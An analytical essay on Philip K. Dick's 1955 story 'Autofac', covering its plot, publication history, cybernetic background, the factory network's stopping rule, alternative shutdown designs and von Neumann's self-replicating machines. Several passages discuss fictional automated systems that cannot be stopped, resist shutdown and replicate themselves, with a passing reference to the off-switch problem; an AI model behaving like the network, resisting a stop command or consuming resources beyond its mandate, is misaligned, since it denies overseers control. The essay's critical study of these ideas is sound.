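# Runaway automated production in Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" and related fiction

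## The story and how it was published

"Autofac" is a science fiction story by the American writer Philip K. Dick (1928–1982), published in *Galaxy Science Fiction* in November 1955. In the story, a planetwide network of automatic factories supplies the survivors of a nuclear war with food and household goods. The survivors decide they would rather supply themselves, but they cannot persuade the factories to shut down, and the factories keep using up the Earth's minerals. "Autofac" is one of the earliest works of fiction about self-replicating machines, which build working copies of themselves from the materials around them. Dick had already written about such machines in "Second Variety" (1953).

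### The plot

Hydrogen bombs in the Total Global Conflict have left much of the country as slag, ash and craters. Five years before the story opens, early in the war, automatic factories called autofacs took over the job of keeping the population alive. An autofac mines its own ore, makes and delivers goods, and repairs and defends itself, all without people. The Institute of Applied Cybernetics had complete control of the network of autofacs, but the war destroyed the knowledge of how to give them orders, and the Institute never passed it on to the survivors. Each autofac keeps to its own area, but the network as a whole has no limit on what it can consume and has already exhausted half a dozen basic minerals.

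People near a factory live well enough on whatever the trucks bring, in tidy settlements of plastic houses. The people Dick's characters call "ruins-squatters" live too far out for deliveries and scrape a living from cleared rubble with a few chickens and a sick horse.

In the opening scene, three men wait beside a road near Kansas City for a driverless delivery truck. Earl Perine and Morrison belong to the local settlement. O'Neill comes from the Chicago area and knows as much about the factories as anyone still does. He once shorted out the fence around the Chicago autofac and got away with some of its data tapes, after which the factory built a better fence. The men want to break the truck's routine. When they smash the goods, the truck unloads an identical set, and when they load the goods back on, it tips them off again. They finally succeed by spitting out the milk and writing on the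 defect form that it is "pizzled", a nonsense word that isn't in the network's vocabulary. The truck then leaves a notice that a factory representative will call.

The factory representative is an upright talking machine that collects data on complaints, using a voice that an Institute technician recorded before the war. O'Neill tries to steer the conversation from milk to how the network can be stopped. The representative gives him the network's stopping rule (the condition under which a machine ends its own operation). The network will begin its "inoperative cycle" only when its output merely duplicates goods that somebody else is making, and its sampling finds nobody else making any. Morrison hits the machine with a steel pipe and the other settlers join in. A repair team rolls into the living room, gathers up the parts and leaves, and a second, identical representative comes through the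 door. It objects to the waste and tells the settlers that raw materials are dangerously low.

That remark gives O'Neill his plan. He and Morrison fly out by helicopter and watch an exploring crew from one autofac pass a line of ore carts from another without either reacting. O'Neill concludes that factories will fight only over something they both lack. The settlements pool their slips for back-ordered goods and work backwards from the missing products to the missing material, which is tungsten. The Detroit and Pittsburgh factories are both short of it, and their equipment overlaps in at least one sector. The settlers strip the metal out of cutting tools, surgical instruments, magnets and electrical switches, pile it up at an equal distance from both factories, and wait in the dark. Pittsburgh's search machines find the heap first and begin hauling it away. Then Detroit's arrive and ram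 the carts. Each factory sends more machines, then guns, then lines up allies, and the Kansas City autofac stamps a notice across the settlement's order list suspending all shipments.

After more than a year without a delivery, the settlers are farming with handmade tools. They have watched the fighting from their fields for thirteen months. One morning O'Neill, his wife Judith and Perine see a flying bomb from the San Francisco factory circle over the Kansas City autofac until a single damaged ore cart slowly returns. The factory opens its entrance for the cart, and the bomb follows it in. O'Neill announces that they have destroyed the network, then asks whether that was what they wanted.

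O'Neill and Morrison climb down through the wreck, hoping to salvage machinery, but everything they find has melted together. At the lowest level they can reach, they feel a vibration in the floor. They burn a hole through the plating and glimpse a sealed chamber where an assembly line is running at full speed, before a mobile unit welds the hole shut. A quarter of a mile away, a nozzle hidden in the rocks is firing small capsules into the sky, and microscopic machinery inside each one begins building a miniature of the factory. Morrison guesses that the capsules are landing all over the Earth. O'Neill wonders whether some are fast enough to leave it. Dick ends the story there and confirms neither guess, though the outline on the *Autofac* page of The World Dick Made, a fan site, describes the replicas as "presumably" taking over the planet.

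### From manuscript to print

Dick was still near the start of his career when he published "Autofac". SF Encyclopedia's *Dick, Philip K* dates his first published story of interest to the genre, "Beyond Lies the Wub", to July 1952. In *Philip K. Dick's Opus* (1975), the critic Darko Suvin treats everything Dick wrote before *The Man in the High Castle* (1962) as preparation for it. Suvin describes 1952 to 1956 as the short-story half of an apprenticeship in which Dick tried out his themes and devices. "Autofac" came late in that period.

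Dick's agent, the Scott Meredith Literary Agency, received the manuscript on 11 October 1954, together with another story, "Service Call". "Autofac", a novelette of about 9,000 words, appeared thirteen months later in the November 1955 issue of *Galaxy*. According to Author Wars' *Galaxy Science Fiction, November 1955*, the issue was a 148-page digest that cost 35 cents, and its cover illustrated a different story, "The Ties of Earth". The British edition of *Galaxy* ran "Autofac" in February 1956, and the French edition followed in August under the title "Le Règne des robots" ("The Reign of the Robots").

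In 1957 Ace Books included the story in a paperback collection, *The Variable Man and Other Stories*. Most of the anthologies containing it appeared in the 1970s, and their titles show what editors thought the story was about. Thomas Disch chose it for *The Ruins of Earth* (1971), and Dick recalled a few years later that Disch had called it one of the earliest ecological warnings in science fiction. Robert Silverberg chose it for *Beyond Control* (1972), and the schoolbook publisher Scott, Foresman included it in *Science Fact/Fiction* (1974). It also appears in *The Best of Philip K. Dick* (1977) and in *Robots, Androids, and Mechanical Oddities* (1984), a university press selection of Dick's stories about machines.

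Anyone looking for "Autofac" now has to check the title and number of each volume. The story is in volume 4 of the five-volume *Collected Stories* of 1987. *Philip K. Dick Collections*, an online list of the contents, gives two titles for that volume, *The Days of Perky Pat* and *The Minority Report*. A 2023 Gollancz edition moved the story to volume 3. Author Wars' *Autofac*, an online bibliography, lists more than fifty printings, most of them without a year. They include a 2017 volume with the same title as the television series *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams*.

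The full story is online in Fandom's *Autofac*, but that copy is a careless scan. It misspells Perine as "Ferine" for most of the story and gets the name right only in the fourth part; the cast list at The World Dick Made has "Earl Perine" throughout. In one line of the interview "pizzled" becomes "Fizzled", which spoils the joke, because the word is supposed to be new to the network. The improved fence at Chicago becomes a better "type offence", and a stray page heading interrupts a sentence about slag and weeds. None of these errors alters the plot.

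### The quarrel with Horace Gold

Dick may not have written all of the magazine text of "Autofac". Horace Gold, the editor of *Galaxy*, often rewrote stories after accepting them, which authors resented. William Tenn, another contributor, recalled finding a paragraph of Gold's musings in the middle of one of his stories. He swore never to send Gold another manuscript, but admitted that he later did.

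*Galaxy* was Dick's main source of income at the time, but he told its editor, Gold, that he would sell him nothing more unless the changes to his stories stopped, "after which he bought nothing from me at all." A letter from Dick's agent, Scott Meredith, dated 17 January 1956, confirms the break, so it came within about three months of the November 1955 issue that carried "Autofac." That story seems to have caused it. Dick was still annoyed in 1973, when he complained that Gold's changes went out under Dick's name and that if Gold disliked a girl in a story he would "take her out and make her a pumpkin." The boycott ended when *Galaxy* bought "War Game," which it printed in 1959.

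It is unclear which words of "Autofac" are Gold's. Dick's complaints describe a general practice, and the pumpkin joke is about girls in stories, of whom "Autofac" has no notable examples. Only comparing the typescript with the magazine text could settle the question. The comparison would also show whether the later books restored anything or simply reprinted the *Galaxy* text. This matters a good deal for interpretations that depend on exact wording. The terms of the stopping rule, for example, take up two sentences, and Gold could have changed either. Interpretations based on the plot are safer, since changing the order of events would have taken much more than a stray paragraph.

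### Cybernetics and automation in 1955

The story relies on two words that were fairly new in 1955. One of them, "cybernetics", came from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who defined it in the title of his 1948 book. The online archive Monoskop gives the full title as *Cybernetics: or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*. The central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its last action, compares it with a target, and adjusts its next action to close the gap. A household thermostat does this when it reads the temperature of a room and switches the furnace on or off. A person reaching for a cup does it too, by seeing how far the hand still has to go. Wiener claimed that one body of mathematics covers both cases, so that engineers and physiologists were in effect studying the same thing.

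Dick's delivery truck is a feedback device of this sort. When its sensors register that the goods are in pieces, it radios the factory, receives instructions, and unloads a replacement. It can respond to many things on the road, but not to people's wish that it would go away, because its sensors don't detect that wish.

Dick's vocabulary also compares animals and machines. He gives the factory representative "effectors" and "proprioceptors", physiological terms for the organs with which a body acts and senses its own position. Standing in the wreckage of the factory, Morrison speaks of "entropy", the physicist's measure of disorder, and says the factory was built to fight it. Wiener had described living bodies and self-regulating machines in much the same terms, as local pockets of order in a world that tends toward disorder. A reader who knew some cybernetics would have caught the allusion.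 The term "cybernetics" has since gone out of fashion, and *Cybernetics* (1996), an online notebook entry, calls it a science "which seems to have dissolved into the others." In 1955, though, an Institute of Applied Cybernetics with control over a country's industry would have sounded like a reasonable guess about the near future.

"Automation" was a word from the factory floor. Earlier machines made workers stronger and faster, but a person still had to feed, watch and correct them. Automation handed those jobs to machines too, so a part could move between stages, pass inspection and trigger corrections without anyone touching it. The autofac takes this to an extreme. Its trucks have no cab, and its inspectors are themselves products of the factory. Even the decision about what people need comes from tapes, which computers of the period used to store instructions. Somebody at the Institute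 recorded these tapes before or during the war. Dick uses the word "automation" near the end, for whatever O'Neill suspects is still running inside the ruin.

Readers of "Autofac" disagree about why nobody can stop the factories. At the start of the story, O'Neill says the survivors have lost the signals that the Institute used, so they have no way the network can process to tell it that the war is over. Some readers instead blame the stopping rule, which requires outside production from people who cannot produce anything while the network holds the machines and raw materials. Looking back in 1976, Dick wrote that he had been wondering whether fully automated factories might come to show "the instinct for survival which organic living entities have." Critics such as Hazel Pierce, who connected the story with planned obsolescence and conditioned buying habits, see the factories as standing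 for an economy that turns out goods whether or not anyone wants them.

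## Whether the fault lies in the messages or in the rule for stopping

While O'Neill, Morrison and Perine wait beside the road for the truck, O'Neill writes out a procedure on his clipboard so that they will know afterwards what they tried. He tells the others that "the problem we have here is one of communication." Morrison agrees that nobody has any contact with the trucks, and Perine thinks contact is impossible because a machine is "blind and deaf." O'Neill answers that the truck obviously reacts to things around it, so certain signals must mean something to it. He thinks the survivors only have to rediscover those signals, perhaps "half a dozen out of a billion possibilities."

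This theory is sensible given what O'Neill knows. The Institute once controlled the network, so working commands must have existed. If he is right, the correct signal would stop the factories, and the hard part would be finding it.

### What the truck registers

The truck follows a strict routine. Perine has worked out that its arrival time shifts by half a second for every extra pound it carries, and the men want to make it break that routine.

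The men begin by tearing open the cartons and smashing everything in them, including a microscope, a radio, razor blades and a great deal of food. The truck replaces the whole load, down to a second copy of the inventory sheet. The men mean the smashing as a refusal, but the factory responds to broken goods by sending more.

Next they put the new load back on the truck. O'Neill says this "may drive it crazy," since it has gone through its whole operation and accomplished nothing. The truck buzzes, starts to leave, then turns around and dumps the cartons again. As the men reload them, it tips them off the far side just as fast. A full truck means the delivery is unfinished, so it keeps unloading.

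The men's third attempt is a rehearsed performance. They drink from a ten-gallon tank of milk, let it run down their chins so that the receptors will detect it, then spit it out and kick the tank over. O'Neill opens a second tank and shouts that it is just as bad, which makes the fault appear to be in the product rather than in one container. For the first time, the truck does something other than deliver. It ejects a metal cylinder containing a form headed "STATE NATURE OF DEFECT" and a punch-stick for marking the boxes.

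O'Neill tells Morrison not to check any of the boxes on the form. If they call the milk sour or contaminated, the factory will run its own tests, find nothing wrong and ignore them. So Morrison writes "pizzled" at the bottom, a complaint the factory has no test for. The truck takes the milk tanks away and leaves a notice about a factory representative. Perine giggles and says they "got across."

O'Neill could fairly claim that his method worked, since in four tries they had gone from dealing with a truck to getting a response from a machine that could talk. But the factory had received only a report of a defect it couldn't look up.

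### The missing box on the form

The philosopher Colin Koopman discusses "Autofac" on pages 173 and 174 of *How We Became Our Data* (2019), at the start of a chapter called "Redesign." He writes that the story "poignantly captured the concern of its moment," and begins to argue that the politics of information is separate from the politics of communication. Communication here concerns who gets to speak, who listens and whether they understand each other, while information concerns the categories that somebody set before anyone spoke. In a review of the book, *The Depth Conditions of Possibility*, Erkan (2020) explains that Koopman thinks data has a politics of its own, located in its formats.

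The defect form shows what such a politics might look like. Morrison reads out ten boxes: contaminated, bacterial, sour, rancid, incorrectly labeled, broken, crushed, cracked, bent and soiled. Each describes something wrong with the milk or its container, and none lets a customer say they don't want any milk. Whoever designed the form decided, perhaps without thinking about it, that customers might object to a product's quality but never to its being made.

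O'Neill's trick works only because the format has one gap, the blank space. The gap doesn't help for long, because the network then has to match whatever people write there to its taped vocabulary. O'Neill talks as if the survivors had lost a set of passwords. But if the trouble lies in the format, even someone fluent in the network's language couldn't say the important thing, because the language has no term for it. A reader who follows Koopman is therefore about halfway between O'Neill's theory and the view that the rule itself is at fault.

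### Wiener's warnings

Norbert Wiener, whose word "cybernetics" Dick borrowed for the Institute, had considered machines that faithfully carry out the wrong order. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers, Wiener (1950) advised that anyone who knows the old tales of spirits in bottles and finds a djinnee in one had better leave it there. Dick could have read this before he wrote "Autofac," though nothing shows that he did.

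Wiener (1960) gave a fuller version of the warning five years after the story, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued that, contrary to common belief, people cannot always interfere with a machine they built. The machine may work so much faster than its operators that they understand what it has done only after it has finished. He compared them to a driver who sees a wall too late to brake.

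Wiener then used two medical conditions to distinguish two ways of losing control. A paralysed patient cannot move his muscles, while a patient with ataxia, a disorder of coordination, may have healthy muscles but fall over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. Like the patient with ataxia, an operator may be able to switch a machine off but not realise that it is time to do so. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity goes bankrupt because of a huge stock of unsalable bottles made "before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier."

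Both parts of Wiener's main advice apply to "Autofac." People who give a machine an incomplete description of their purpose should expect bad results. If they cannot interrupt the machine once it starts, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. Elsewhere in the article, he imagined a machine that learns to fight from war games and wins "on points" while losing everything its country cares about, including national survival. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes several of these passages for their overlap with that forum's discussions of AI risk.

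The bottle factory fits Dick's network very well in one respect. The Institute's instructions describe people's needs incompletely, because they cover what a human diet requires but not what the humans would like to do about it. However, the factory's owner has a working switch and lacks information, whereas the settlers, like the paralysed patient, know that it is time to stop and have no switch. The network has been running for five years, so they have had plenty of time to notice, but they lack a person or procedure with the authority to interrupt it. Wiener's argument about time scales therefore explains less about "Autofac" than his remark about purposes does.

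### An abandoned city in "Dumb Waiter"

O'Neill's theory would have been close to the truth in an earlier story, Walter M. Miller Jr.'s "Dumb Waiter," which also concerns automatic services that outlast a war. It came out in *Astounding Science Fiction* in April 1952, according to Author Wars' *Dumb Waiter*, three and a half years before "Autofac." Worlds Without End's *Reviewing Miller, Part 3* describes a city whose inhabitants have gone but whose computer, Central, still runs the police, the traffic and the energy bills. Robot policemen arrest jaywalkers and put them in crumbling jails, where machines bring them empty trays until they starve. Rusty bombers take off every day on bombing runs, though they have no bombs left.

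Central is obeying orders that made sense for an inhabited city at war, and nobody has replaced them. The country people who survived want to wreck every machine in the place. Mitch, a stranger on his way into the city, thinks somebody who can reach the computer could instead give it new orders and keep what is useful. The two sides are arguing about a machine that follows its instructions and would act differently if they changed.

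Like Mitch, O'Neill wants to take over the equipment and run it for the survivors, and he turns to destruction only after the interview fails. But Mitch can go straight to a computer, while O'Neill has only a complaints form to fill in at the roadside. The machines also differ in how badly they behave. An empty tray is plainly a mistake, and anyone who saw it would correct it. The milk in "Autofac" is real and wholesome, and the network has a reason for sending it.

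### A plea that gets an answer

That reason comes out in the interview, which casts doubt on O'Neill's theory. The factory representative opens with a recorded warning that it is no use treating it as human, because it is "not capable of conceptual thought." Yet when the factory's analysis finds nothing wrong with the rejected milk, the representative correctly infers that the customers must be applying standards the network does not have. It asks what "pizzled" means and whether O'Neill can define it in other words.

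O'Neill defines the nonsense word "pizzled" as the condition of a product "that is manufactured when no need exists." This definition finally gets across, in plain English, what he has been trying to say since the truck arrived. The representative then checks the milk against it. The tapes describe milk as essential to the human diet, and the network controls all the equipment for making synthetic milk. The milk therefore meets a need that nobody else can meet, so it isn't pizzled by O'Neill's definition.

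He tries again, saying that the settlers have decided to go without milk until they can find some cows. The representative replies that this is contrary to the tapes and that there are no cows. Morrison offers to make synthetic milk himself if the network will hand over the machines. The representative tells him that deliveries will continue until the community finds another source. Perine shouts back that the network owns every possible source.

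Finally O'Neill blocks the door and tells the representative that the war is over, the settlers want to run the equipment themselves, and nobody needs the network any more. The representative answers that the inoperative cycle "is not geared to begin until network production merely duplicates outside production." Its sampling shows no outside production, so the network will carry on.

O'Neill had believed that the network was still running because it hadn't been told the war was over. Now a person standing a few feet away tells it, and nothing changes, because the condition for stopping doesn't depend on the war or on the settlers' wishes. The network compares its own production with other people's production, and the settlers have none.

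O'Neill can still defend his theory. The representative is a machine that collects data about complaints, and nothing in the scene suggests that it can pass a change of policy to whatever part of the network could carry it out. It may therefore be unable to act on a request to close the factories. The Institute presumably sent its orders by another route, with proof of who was sending them. If so, the settlers have made themselves understood but have not reached any part of the network that takes orders. This theory is weaker than O'Neill's original one, because it no longer matters whether the network understands them.

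### How the rule blocks its own condition

The network's own operation keeps the condition for stopping from being met. Just before he swings the pipe for the second time, Morrison calls the rule a paradox and a "word game," but strictly speaking it isn't a paradox, because it contains no contradiction and one can easily describe a world in which the condition is met.

People need materials and machines to produce goods. The network holds the machinery, and search teams from every factory hunt for the last scraps of ore. O'Neill explains that the Institute gave the network top priority, with "we mere people" second. So people produce nothing. Because the sampling finds no human production, the network keeps running and its search teams take the next deposit.

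Perine asks whether the Institute included some limit on expansion. The only limit is the boundary around each factory's area. These boundaries keep the factories from getting in each other's way, but they don't limit the total amount mined, because the areas together cover most of the places worth mining. O'Neill says that "the network itself is unbounded," even though each factory obeys its own limit.

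An example with invented numbers shows why it matters who gets the ore first. Suppose there are 100 units of ore, each unit makes one unit of goods, and the network uses 10 units of ore a year. The stopping rule takes effect once people can make 10 units of goods a year themselves, because the network's output would then only duplicate theirs.

In the first case, the network takes all the ore that is found, so people get none and make nothing. It uses up the last of the ore in year 10, and the condition for stopping is never met.

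In the second case, people may claim the ore they can use, and the network takes its 10 units from what remains. People start from almost nothing but double their output each year as they build up tools and skill.

| Year | Ore left if the network claims first | People's output if they claim first | Ore left if people claim first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 89 |
| 2 | 80 | 2 | 77 |
| 3 | 70 | 4 | 63 |
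| 4 | 60 | 8 | 45 |

In year 5 people could make 16 units, more than the network's 10, so the network stops with 45 units still in the ground. The stopping rule is worded the same in both cases, and only the order of the claims differs.

First claim on the ore isn't always enough, though, because people also have to catch up before it runs out. Suppose their output grows by one unit a year instead of doubling. After seven years they are making 7 units a year, and they and the network have used 98 of the 100 units of ore. The ore runs out before people can make 10 units a year, so the network never stops of its own accord.

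Stopping the network also doesn't save any ore in this example. If people take over in year 5 and make the same 10 units a year, the remaining 45 units last until the middle of year 9. That is sooner than if the network had kept everything for itself, because for four years two producers were digging instead of one. But people can choose to use less, recycle, or do without milk, which no instruction allows the network to do.

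### Other ways to make the network stop

The designers deserve some sympathy. They were writing instructions during a nuclear war for machines meant to keep people alive, and their rule errs on the side of feeding people, since it keeps the food coming until somebody else can supply it. A rule that shut the factory when customers refused the goods would have suited O'Neill, but it would also have let three men at a roadside cut off a whole settlement by spitting out some milk. It is unclear whether the designers could have written a better rule without creating a worse danger.

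An obvious addition is a stop command. The network probably had one, or something equivalent, and the survivors' predicament shows how easily such a command can be lost. Teaching the command to many people would have guarded against this, but then an enemy who captured any one technician could have switched off a country's food supply. A stop command also helps only if the machine obeys it. Whether it will is a separate problem, which AI researchers have since studied with a model called the off-switch game.

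The designers could instead have set a time limit, so that the factories closed after, say, five years. But nobody in the first months of a war knows how long it will last, and if it lasted six years, the people the limit was meant to free would starve. Making the limit renewable wouldn't solve this, because somebody has to send the renewal. The disaster that destroyed the stop command would destroy the renewal command too, and the factories would close whether or not people could feed themselves. Even so, the settlers might have done better under a time limit than they do in the story. In the example above, a five-year limit leaves 50 units of ore. In "Autofac" it would also have left the factories intact, and O'Neill, who wants machines above all, might have had some to work with instead of fused metal.

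A reserve for people addresses the trap more directly, because it changes who gets the materials. In the example the reserve could be small. People who double their output each year need 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, so setting aside 15 units is enough to bring the network to a stop in year 5. But somebody has to choose the figure in advance, and it depends on how fast people learn. If their output rises by one unit a year, they need 45 units before they can make 10. That leaves the network 55, which runs out halfway through year 6, when people can supply only 6 of the 10 units they need. A reserve of ore alone also isn't enough, because a tungsten deposit doesn't help people who have no furnace. A useful reserve would have to include machines and cover each mineral separately across all the factories, and no factory in the network is responsible for the total.

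Finally, the network could have reduced its output gradually. Under the rule in the story, it produces at full rate until outside production matches it. If it instead cut its output by one unit for every unit people made, total use in the example would stay at 10 a year, and year 5 would begin with 60 units in the ground instead of 45. This would have spared the settlers some of the waste they complain of, but the network would still not cut its output until people began producing.

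### Whether the settlers' own goods would have counted

The settlers eventually start producing for themselves, after the factories begin fighting over tungsten and deliveries cease. In the fourth part of the story, in the Fandom text, they grow wheat and vegetables, hammer out tools, weave coarse but sturdy cloth, and exchange goods by horse-drawn cart. They also convert a few trucks to run on wood. Farming is the first thing they manage to do for themselves, and Wiener had remarked in 1950 that machinery put less pressure on farm labourers than on factory workers, because of the ground they have to cover and the changing weather and crops.

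This is outside production in any ordinary sense. Dick never tests whether it would have started the inoperative cycle, and the wording allows more than one answer.

The representative promises to supply milk until the community finds another source, which suggests that the network judges each product separately. On that reading, the settlers' wheat and cloth might have ended deliveries of flour and clothing while the milk kept coming. But the sentence about the inoperative cycle refers to network production as a whole. The truck in the opening scene carried microscopes, radios and medical supplies, and the settlers, who work with hammers and horses, make none of these. If they have to match everything, a year of farming brings them hardly any closer to doing so. Quality may also count, since the representative speaks of "high-grade pasteurized milk-substitute" and of testing standards that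 apply throughout the network. Unbleached homespun might fail those standards.

There is also some reason to doubt the sampling. The representative says that there is no outside production, but soon afterwards O'Neill and Morrison fly over ruins-squatters, who live beyond the reach of the deliveries, growing vegetables and keeping chickens. Either the network doesn't sample that far away or it doesn't count what it finds there. A few rows of wilting vegetables would not have satisfied the rule under any reading, but the representative's "no" is wrong, or at least careless, and the whole decision rests on it alone. By the time the settlements are producing steadily, conditions for sampling are much worse, because the factories have sent their representatives into battle and wrecked ones are rusting around the Kansas City autofac.

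During the war, the factories stop making consumer goods, so the settlers have nothing left to duplicate. The factories make weapons instead, which the settlers do not make at all. In the literal sense, the network duplicates outside production even less than it did before the war.

The best chance for a test comes in the last scene. The capsules from the nozzle start building small factories, some of which will presumably grow near settlements that have been feeding and clothing themselves for a year. If the new factories follow the old rule for stopping, their first round of sampling would detect local production, which no earlier round did. If they also keep the old priority over materials, they may take the ore before the settlers' workshops develop much further. Dick ends the story before any of the factories is large enough to send out a truck.

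The order of events in the fourth part still counts against the rule. The rule requires people to produce before the network can stop, but the settlers begin to produce only after the deliveries have ceased. Before that they had tools, spare parts and trucks, and evidently land that would grow wheat, but they had little reason to plough while a truck brought food every day. The free goods, as well as the network's priority over ore, kept their output at zero.

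### Which explanation fits the story better

The opening scene supports blaming the messages, as does O'Neill's statement that the Institute once had complete control. The interview is better evidence, and it supports blaming the rule. O'Neill's account of the lost signals is a guess. He is the best-informed man available, but he has never seen one of the signals work. The representative's account of the stopping rule comes from the network itself and matches how the network behaves. O'Neill also predicts that the network will stop once it learns what people want, but it continues after he tells it in words it can process.

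The argument doesn't depend only on the rule's exact wording, which Horace Gold may have altered when he edited the story for *Galaxy*. The representative has already given the same reply about milk, in different terms, and Perine has pointed out the trap. An editor would have had to rewrite most of the conversation to remove the rule.

The network refuses because of its rule, but the refusal is permanent only because the Institute and its signals were lost. If one member of the Institute had survived with the right codes, he could have given people first claim on the ore or closed the factories in a morning. O'Neill is right that the survivors are missing some knowledge, but he is wrong that telling the network the war is over would have been enough, because someone would still have had to change its instructions.

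The tungsten plan is the settlers' only attempt that involves neither a message nor the rule for stopping. It stops the deliveries within a day and wrecks the factories within thirteen months, but the inoperative cycle never begins, and an assembly line below the Kansas City ruin is still running. This ending is consistent with the rule, since a network that has not met its condition for stopping would be expected to resume production if it could. The rule doesn't explain why factories built to feed people suspend every shipment to fight over a heap of scrap, or why one of them scatters copies of itself across the Earth, behaviour that Dick later connected with the survival instinct of living things.

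## The factories as living things

In his 1976 account of "Autofac," Dick guesses that fully automated factories "might begin to show the instinct for survival" found in living creatures "and perhaps develop similar solutions." Philip K. Dick Fans, an online guide to his work, includes this remark with two other descriptions of the story. Hazel Pierce attributes the settlers' failure to the "sheer complexity" of the factories' "survival programming," which credits the engineers. Steven Owen Godersky sees in the factories "a mechanical vitality and some very human characteristics."

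Dick makes a bolder claim than Pierce. He says that nobody programmed the instinct and that it appeared once automation had gone far enough. But he wrote this more than twenty years after the story, so his claim needs support from the story itself.

### What the factories do

The factories get stronger when people damage them, much as a body that has survived an infection is often better prepared for the next one. Chicago did so after O'Neill's raid on what Dick calls its "posterior brain". When the settlers later attack the representative, O'Neill turns away in disgust, because they will "only teach it to build more defenses." The repair team also works like part of a body. Small units climb off a half-track "mother-bug", burrow in among the struggling people and carry away the wreck, including a stray gear. A replacement is already at the door, one of a corps of representatives that filtered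 through the town "like a horde of ants" until one of them happened upon O'Neill.

The factories also forage. O'Neill calls them "raw material-tropic", adapting the botanical term for how a shoot bends towards light. At the tungsten heap, the first Pittsburgh search-bug sits still for several minutes, examines the metal, and then rolls one way and another. The pattern baffles the men until other search-bugs appear. "Like bees," O'Neill says. A honeybee that has found flowers dances on the comb to show other foragers the direction and distance. The first Pittsburgh ore carts arrive about ten minutes later.

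Detroit's first machine destroys itself by ramming the lead cart, but the weapons improve quickly. Representatives that used to collect complaints go into battle, Atlanta sends boring moles to wreck the deep levels of the Kansas City factory, and other factories sink mines against the moles. Judith says the last bombs were better than anything in the human war. The attack that finishes Kansas City is a kind of ambush, with the damaged ore cart as bait, and Judith cries "Like wild animals!" as the flying bomb dives.

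Real animals in the story solve similar problems. From the helicopter, O'Neill watches birds chase a ground squirrel, which dives into a crack it has prepared in the slag. Elsewhere, rats build huts of bone and rubble, and a mutant wren sleeps in a coat of rags. By the end of the war the factories have refuges too. O'Neill knows that they were dividing into sealed sections, "trying to preserve repair units intact, to re-form the composite factory." The factories also resemble plants. Perine grumbles that the vines on the ruins are "taking over the world," and among those vines O'Neill and Morrison later find the nozzle that fires the metal seeds. The nozzle changes its angle with every shot, so the capsules scatter, and one smashes against the mountainside, much as a plant that sheds its seed on the wind loses a lot of it.

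Some of this is only simile, from frightened characters or the narrator, and is not evidence of how the factories work. The narrator also explains the tungsten fight more plainly, saying that the two factories act "blindly, mechanically, in the grip of inflexible directives."

Only the individual autofac defends, repairs and copies itself. The trucks and search-bugs don't protect themselves. The representative stands "unprotesting" while Morrison beats it, and the Detroit machine is a suicide weapon. The network doesn't protect itself either, since its members spend thirteen months wrecking one another. This fits Dick's comparison rather well, because an animal's body survives the loss of millions of cells, and its species takes no steps to preserve itself. If anything in the story is alive, it is the single factory, with the trucks and bugs as its cells and the network as only a population.

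### How a machine can build a copy of itself

The metal seeds are the best evidence for Dick's view, because many machines have defences but reproduction seems to belong to living things. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out in 1948 how a machine could reproduce. Organisms reproduce without getting simpler, but his *General and Logical Theory of Automata* begins with a reason to think machines could not. A machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it and the equipment to carry out that description. It therefore seems that the builder must be more complicated than what it builds, so each generation must be simpler than the last.

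Von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir full of loose parts, of perhaps a dozen kinds. It has three working components and a set of instructions:

- The constructor, A, reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description it receives, without acting on it.
- The controller, C, makes the other two work in the right order.
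- The description, I, plays the part of a punched tape, though it too consists of ordinary parts.

The three components together form a machine, D = A + B + C. Inserting a description of D, called I<sub>D</sub>, into D produces a new machine, E = D + I<sub>D</sub>.

When E starts up, the controller first has the constructor carry out I<sub>D</sub>, which produces a second D, complete but with no description inside. The controller then has the copier duplicate I<sub>D</sub> and inserts the duplicate into the second D. Finally, it releases the new machine, D + I<sub>D</sub>, which is another E.

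E has to both carry out the description and copy it. If E only carried it out, it would build a D with nothing to read, which could build nothing. If E only copied it, it would fill the reservoir with tapes and no machines. The description can't include itself, because it would then have to describe a machine containing a description, which contains a description, and so on without end. The copier avoids this by reproducing the existing tape mark by mark, without interpreting it.

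In *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020), a history of the idea, Taylor and Dorin compare von Neumann's self-reproducing machine to a Lego kit whose instruction manual is itself made of Lego. Their chapter *From Idea to Reality* uses the term "maker-replicator" for a machine that copies itself and also manufactures other things. Von Neumann's design allowed for this, since a machine whose description also covers another device will build that device as well as a copy of itself. An autofac is a maker-replicator that produces milk, radios and razor blades.

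Von Neumann noted that the description functions roughly as a gene does, although he thought a real gene probably holds only general cues. He also saw that descendants would inherit random changes to the description. Most such changes would be fatal, but a machine with a change confined to F would still reproduce and would only make something different.

Von Neumann's scheme leaves out much that an autofac needs. Taylor and Dorin point out that it has no source of energy and no means of maintaining itself, so any outside damage could easily ruin it. Dick describes mining, repair and defence at length but leaves the copying of instructions to the reader's imagination. By von Neumann's reasoning, each capsule must carry a description of the factory and some way of passing it on, or the new factories will be unable to reproduce. Dick shows one factory producing miniature factories but never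 shows a miniature factory producing another, so the comparison with living things rests on a single generation.

### What Dick could have known in 1954

John von Neumann lectured on self-reproducing machines before Dick's agent received the manuscript of "Autofac" in October 1954. In a March 1955 letter to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, von Neumann (1955) mentions that he spoke on the subject at the California Institute of Technology on 20 September 1948 and that John Wiley printed the lecture in 1951. Some writers have nevertheless claimed that Dick came first. *I'm Sterile—but My Robot's Not*, a student essay by Srinivasan (2001), quotes and disputes the claim, in Anders Sandberg's online glossary, that "Autofac" "actually seems to precede John von Neumann's original paper about self-reproducing machines."

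The same letter suggests how the mistake could have arisen. Von Neumann calls his work on self-reproduction "very incomplete" and says he is still writing it up in detail. He died in 1957, and the full treatment, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, came out only in 1966, eleven years after "Autofac."

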